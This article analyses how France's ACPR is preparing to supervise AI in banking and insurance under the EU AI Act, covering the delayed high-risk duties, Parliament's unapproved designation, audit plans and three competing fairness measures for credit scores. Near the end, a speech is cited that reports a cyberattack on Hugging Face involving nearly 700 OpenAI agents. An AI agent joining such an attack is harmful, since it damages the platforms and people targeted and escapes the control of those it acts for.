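In his November article, Beau extended the idea to AI that the Act does not class as high-risk. Because the two sets of rules are similar, he expected the ACPR to run a relatively unified system of oversight for both. He also acknowledged that although banking and insurance rules already apply to algorithms, in practice those algorithms are "currently not subject to very comprehensive oversight".

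### The firms' objection: too many rules

Paris Europlace, the association that promotes Paris as a financial centre, put the industry's case to the Commission in September 2024. In the passage that the HCJP quotes, it argued that finance was already more heavily regulated than other sectors, and that rules on consumer credit, data, outsourcing and operational risk already covered AI. It therefore opposed any additional AI regulation specific to finance. This is close to the governor's view of the overlap, but the association's argument does not show that the existing rules deal with discrimination.

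Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, commented on EIOPA's draft opinion and warned of dual supervision, with one authority responsible for high-risk systems under the AI Act and another for everything else. It also asked whether EIOPA meant to apply the Act's risk management requirements for high-risk systems to every use of AI in insurance.

The French plan largely answers the first point, because the ACPR would be responsible for both groups of systems. The second point is harder to dismiss, because EIOPA's opinion covers most of the headings in the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, though EIOPA says that it is only clarifying existing principles and that firms can tailor them to the system.

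Actuaries made an argument similar to the European Central Bank's about regression scores. In its summary of the same consultation, the AAE (2025) argued that supervisors should not expect the same governance for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression, as for opaque systems. A risk-based approach can allow lighter requirements for documentation and explainability, but not for bias, because a transparent model can still be biased.

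EU legislators have since taken up the concern about duplication. According to Recital 4 of the Digital Omnibus, in the text published by the Council of the EU (2026), the Commission and national authorities should make sure that the supervision of sectoral laws does not create overlaps. Recitals guide interpretation but impose no duties of their own.

### The consumer advocates' objection: too little coverage

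Finance Watch, a non-profit that campaigns for financial reform in the public interest, wants the opposite. *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2025) summarises a March 2025 report by Finance Watch's chief economist, Thierry Philipponnat. The report calls for extending the AI Act to all financial services, making providers liable for damage their systems' outputs cause, and checking financial regulation for gaps.

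Finance Watch explained its reasoning most clearly in its submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It argued that financial regulation depends on someone being able to trace a decision to its causes, and that AI systems produce outputs without clear explanations. If nobody can explain a credit assessment or an insurance price, customers and regulators may struggle to detect errors and bias. The submission goes too far in treating such outputs as beyond human analysis by definition. People can analyse the outputs of a regression, and can partly analyse those of the models that teams examined in the ACPR's 2021 tech sprint. But the concern about undetected bias does not depend on that claim.

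In his article, Beau agrees that the Act leaves out uses that could do serious harm, including automated trading, business lending and car insurance, but says that the ACPR is responsible for supervising AI in those areas under financial law. In July 2026, ACPR staff repeated that the authority already had these powers, but said it did not yet use them in practice. They also observed that the Act's two high-risk uses are not where banks and insurers use AI most.

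The ACPR could narrow part of the gap through enforcement, without new legislation. The rest concerns individual rights. If an AI pricing model produces an unusually high quote for a driver, the ACPR could examine the insurer, and EIOPA's opinion would give it grounds to ask about fairness. But the driver has no right to an explanation under Article 86, and the insurer does not have to register the model or assess its effect on fundamental rights. Only legislators could change that, or create the liability regime that Finance Watch wants.

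## 2026: a later start, an unfinished designation and the ACPR's first methods

Villeroy de Galhau offered the ACPR as enforcer in October 2024 and promised in a speech on 9 October 2025 to keep the burden light. The high-risk duties were then due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The delay gave the ACPR time to work out how it would examine a credit score and gave the French Parliament more time to confirm the ACPR in the role. Parliament had still not done so by early December 2026.

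### Why the EU moved the date

The AI Act sets its requirements in general terms and does not specify, for example, how much accuracy is enough or which test for bias to use. The detail should come from harmonised standards, which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing. A system that follows these standards is presumed to meet the requirements they cover.

The standards were late, and a May 2026 report by the Sénat, the upper house of the French Parliament, gives this as the reason negotiators rushed the AI part of the omnibus through before August. The missing standards include those on data quality and cybersecurity, where a bank's compliance with financial regulation does not count as compliance with the AI Act.

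Under the Commission's proposal of November 2025, the date the duties took effect would have depended on when the standards were available. According to ACPR staff, the political agreement of 7 May 2026 set fixed dates instead. Firms can plan around fixed dates, but the duties may take effect before the standards are ready. On 1 July the ACPR was still waiting for the standards, and the Commission had yet to publish its guidelines on the high-risk requirements and on how the Act fits with other EU laws. The guidelines on other laws matter most for the governor's promise, because they could support or contradict his view that firms already do much of what the Act requires.

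Recital 3 of the amending law, the European Union's *Règlement 2026/1744* (2026), presents the changes as targeted fixes for problems in applying the Act. Some duties kept their original start date. Since 2 August 2026, for example, providers of customer-service chatbots have had to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system.

### Who supervises a bought-in system, and who may test it

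The omnibus also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. If one company develops both a general-purpose model and an AI system based on it, the AI Office becomes the only authority that can supervise the system. Without an exception, the AI Office would have supervised any loan-assessment tool that an AI company had built on its own model.

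There is an exception for finance, but the ACPR and the CNIL described it differently at the same meeting on 1 July. ACPR staff said that national authorities remain responsible for systems *used by* financial institutions, while the CNIL's slides referred to systems whose *provider* is a financial institution. If a bank buys a credit-scoring system from an AI company that built it on its own model, the ACPR would supervise the system under the ACPR's reading, but the AI Office would supervise it under the CNIL's. The ACPR's reading fits better with Article 74, which makes financial supervisors responsible for the systems that institutions use as well as those they provide. It also avoids the odd result that a bank's supervisor for the same lending decision would depend on who supplied its software.

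Testing for bias becomes easier, because deployers as well as providers may now use sensitive data for it where strictly necessary. A bank presumably has to use less sensitive data if that is enough to detect bias in a score it has bought. The CNIL pointed out that providers and deployers are allowed to look for bias in any AI system but are not obliged to. A car insurer may therefore test its prices for ethnic bias, but the AI Act does not require it to.

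### A designation that Parliament has not approved

The French government put its choice of authorities into the DDADUE bill, which adapts national law to many unrelated EU rules. The bill reached the Sénat in November 2025 with 70 articles, 12 of which went to the finance committee. A report from another Sénat committee described the digital part as mainly naming authorities to enforce new EU regulations.

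The Sénat adopted the bill at first reading on 18 February 2026 (Sénat, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, 2026). The government had chosen the accelerated procedure, which allows a joint committee of the two houses to seek a compromise after one reading in each.

On 1 July, ACPR staff opened their presentation by warning that all of it assumed a designation Parliament had yet to approve. On 3 December, actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* (2026), an article for company lawyers, reported that Parliament had still not adopted the bill and that the government had just filed another one, with 52 articles. Vie publique's official file on the new bill, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, dates its documents to 25 November.

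The ACPR's role is therefore still a proposal. The new bill covers the AI Act along with other subjects, including foreign investment and environmental crime. It may take over the designations from the first bill, but it could also deal with other parts of the Act. Its future is uncertain, as the headline suggests. Parliament has a year before the high-risk duties start, and a presidential election falls in the middle of that year.

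The ACPR can argue that it needs no bill, because Article 74 makes the financial supervisor the market surveillance authority unless a state decides otherwise. But its staff treat Parliament's approval as necessary. A bank facing an order or a penalty would probably contest the ACPR's powers if no French law had granted them.

The first bill would make the ACPR the market surveillance authority for the uses specific to finance. The CNIL would handle market surveillance of high-risk systems, enforce some of the Act's bans and protect fundamental rights, according to slides that Félicien Vallet, the head of its AI department, presented in July. The omnibus requires authorities that protect fundamental rights to cooperate with market surveillance authorities. If Parliament gives the ACPR and the CNIL these roles, the CNIL would have to help the ACPR when a credit score appears to discriminate.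 The governor's offer in October 2024 did not include this kind of cooperation.

### The governor's last speech

On 21 May 2026, two weeks after the political agreement on the omnibus, Villeroy de Galhau presented the ACPR's annual report for the eleventh and last time, without mentioning the AI Act.

Villeroy de Galhau spoke about AI mainly as a cyber threat. He called cybersecurity "a genuine systemic risk" and pointed to a recent "quantum leap" in the performance of some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. He said supervisors and firms would have to react ever more quickly. He later grouped AI with quantum computing and tokenisation, the recording of assets as digital tokens, as changes that disrupt business models and alter firms' relations with their suppliers. He came closest to the concerns of the AI Act when he added that these changes were forcing a rethink of customer protection.

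His call for simpler supervision is more relevant to the ACPR's future role. He argued that French banks and insurers had become much safer, so supervision should now focus more on simplification and competitiveness, with requirements proportionate to the risks. He said the ACPR should set an example, because "a competent supervisor masters its procedures rather than continually adding new ones".

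That advice suits prudential supervision, where procedures have accumulated for years, but it is harder to follow for AI, where the ACPR has to create procedures before it can simplify them.

Emmanuel Moulin took over on 2 June, and a month later ACPR staff showed the industry how much they still had to build.

### What the ACPR plans to audit

The July roadmap partly explains the "methodological leap" that the governor mentioned in 2024 without describing it. The ACPR wants to collect information on firms' AI systems, rate their risks and use this to decide which ones to examine. It will need to be selective, because a 2025 ACPR survey found that almost all banks and insurers already used AI. Denis Beau (2026) cited the survey in *Intelligence artificielle : les nouvelles frontières du risque*, a speech to securities lawyers on 9 September 2026.

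The ACPR's audits will concentrate on four areas. For a credit score, they raise roughly these questions:

- **Performance and robustness:** does the score predict defaults well, and does it still do so when the economy changes?
- **Explainability:** can the bank give a refused applicant, or an auditor, a reason that reflects how the score works?
- **Fairness:** does the score put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage?
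- **Cybersecurity and privacy:** can an attacker manipulate the model or extract personal data from it?

Firms will have to build the staff and tools to prove that they comply, while the ACPR checks that their controls work in practice. The ACPR can get technical help from PEReN, a government unit of data scientists that assists regulators, from the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and from research institutes such as Inria. It is also working with other French and European supervisors, but the common European method the governor wanted does not exist yet.

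Work on explainability is further along because of the 2021 tech sprint. ACPR staff concluded from it that people too often treat explanation as purely technical and forget the audience, and that an explanation can mislead. They planned workshops from summer 2026 on systems that firms already use, and a discussion paper for late 2026 or early 2027. They said fairness is probably the authority's newest technical subject.

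### Three measures of fairness

On the day of the July meeting, the ACPR published *L'équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper on fairness. It draws on scientific literature and on workshops held in 2025, where volunteer firms asked supervisors to clarify the rules. The three authors work for the ACPR but state that the paper does not express the authority's official position.

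They distinguish disparity, bias and discrimination. A disparity is any systematic difference between groups. It becomes a bias if it departs from a relevant norm. A bias is discrimination if it is unacceptable given the harm, the rights affected and the law. If a lender refuses young applicants more often because they earn less, that is a disparity. Statistics can be used to detect it, but deciding whether it is discrimination takes a legal judgement.

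Researchers have proposed many ways to compare how a model treats different groups. Chhun and colleagues sort them into three families:

- **Independence** requires the same refusal rate in every group.
- **Separation** requires the same error rates. Reliable borrowers should face the same risk of refusal whatever their group, and so should future defaulters.
- **Sufficiency** requires a decision to mean the same thing in every group. Among the people refused, the same share would have defaulted, and likewise among the people accepted.

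A lender can rarely meet even two of these conditions at once, although each seems like a minimum requirement for fairness. For example, a bank might score two groups of 100 loan applicants, with 10 future defaulters in group A and 30 in group B. In each group, the score flags 80% of the defaulters and, by mistake, 10% of the reliable borrowers. The bank refuses everyone it flags.

| | Group A | Group B |
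|---|---|---|
| Future defaulters | 10 | 30 |
| Defaulters flagged | 8 | 24 |
| Reliable borrowers flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Total refused | 17 | 31 |
| Share of those refused who would have defaulted | 47% | 77% |
| Share of those accepted who default | 2% | 9% |

The score satisfies separation, since its error rates are identical in both groups. But it fails independence, because applicants in group B are almost twice as likely to be turned down. It also fails sufficiency, because a flag is correct less than half the time in group A but about three times in four in group B.

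Suppose the bank wants equal refusal rates and turns down 24 people in each group. In group A, it has to refuse seven more applicants. Only two defaulters remain among those it had accepted, so at least five of the seven would have repaid. In group B, it has to accept seven people whom the score had flagged. If the bank instead wants a flag to mean the same in both groups, it has to widen the gap in refusals, either by refusing more people in group B, including less risky ones, or by refusing fewer in group A.

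A better model would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Let *d* be the share of future defaulters in a group, *t* the share of defaulters whom the score flags and *f* the share of reliable borrowers whom it flags. Then:

refusal rate = *f* + *d*(*t* − *f*)

share of flags that are correct = *dt* / (*dt* + (1 − *d*)*f*)

Separation means that *t* and *f* are the same in both groups. If *d* differs, the refusal rates can match only if *t* equals *f*, but the score would then be useless because it would flag reliable borrowers as often as defaulters. Unless the score catches no defaulters, flags can be equally reliable in both groups only if *f* is zero. For acceptances to be equally reliable too, the score would have to catch every defaulter. Independence and sufficiency also conflict. If both groups had the same refusal rate, the same default rate among refused borrowers and the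 same default rate among accepted ones, they would have the same overall default rate, which they do not.

This has already caused a public dispute outside finance. Chhun and colleagues cite COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool gave a high-risk rating to 45% of black defendants who did not reoffend, against 23% of white defendants who did not. Defenders of the tool replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica was applying the separation criterion and the defenders were applying sufficiency, so both could be right about the numbers.

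### Choosing a measure

The choice of measure changes who bears the consequences of errors. In the paper's example, the favoured group contains 80 reliable borrowers and the disadvantaged group contains 50. Under independence, the bank refuses 20 of the 80 and none of the 50, but it also lends to 10 people in the disadvantaged group who will default. Under separation, it refuses eight of the 80 and five of the 50. Under sufficiency, it refuses four of the 80 and 12 of the 50. According to the paper, these figures are simplified, and other starting assumptions would change them.

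Separation has practical problems, although it looks like a reasonable compromise. To equalise error rates, a bank generally has to apply a different threshold to each group, so two applicants with the same risk may get different answers because of their group. A bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, which the table above assumes is known. It has to estimate this, and Chhun and colleagues report that the methods for doing so have had mixed success.

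They also describe how to assess what a model adds to existing inequality by comparing the gap in its output with the gap in actual outcomes. In the example with groups A and B, refusal rates differ by 14 percentage points and default rates by 20. By that test, the score reduces the disparity, even though it refuses far more people in group B. If the score had widened the gap, the bank would first examine how it trained the model or turned scores into decisions, whereas if the score had only reproduced the gap, the bank would start with the data.

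An audit can also miss discrimination if its groups are too broad. A score may treat men and women equally overall but disadvantage women under 25. Yet dividing customers into smaller groups leaves fewer people in each, which makes it harder to distinguish a real difference from chance. The ACPR's presentation of the paper treats testing one characteristic at a time as the minimum, recommends confidence intervals and rejects any universal threshold for bias.

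The paper leaves the choice of measure to the firm, which should make it at a senior level, justify it and document it. This suits the risk-based approach that the governor promised, since the right test for a mortgage score may not suit a life insurance premium. But a lender could pick whichever measure its score passes. To prevent that, the ACPR would need to be able to say a choice was wrong, and so far it has no official position from which to do so.

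### December 2027

In his September speech, Beau told the lawyers that the ACPR would supervise high-risk systems in lending and insurance from December 2027. He did not repeat the warning from July that Parliament still had to agree. Much as the governor had in 2024, he called the new task a natural extension of the ACPR's work in customer protection and prudential supervision. He said the authority was preparing for it.

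He was also worried about cyberattacks, as the governor had been in May. He said that DORA and the AI Act were probably not enough to contain the most advanced models, and cited an attack that summer on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which nearly 700 OpenAI agents took part. The ACPR was calling internationally for such models to be released gradually, at first only to trusted partners, and for independent capacity to evaluate them. This work is outside the role the governor had asked for, but the same directorate will have to divide its attention between the two.

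The consultation on the fairness paper closed on 30 September, and the ACPR had said it would publish a summary of the responses by the end of 2026.
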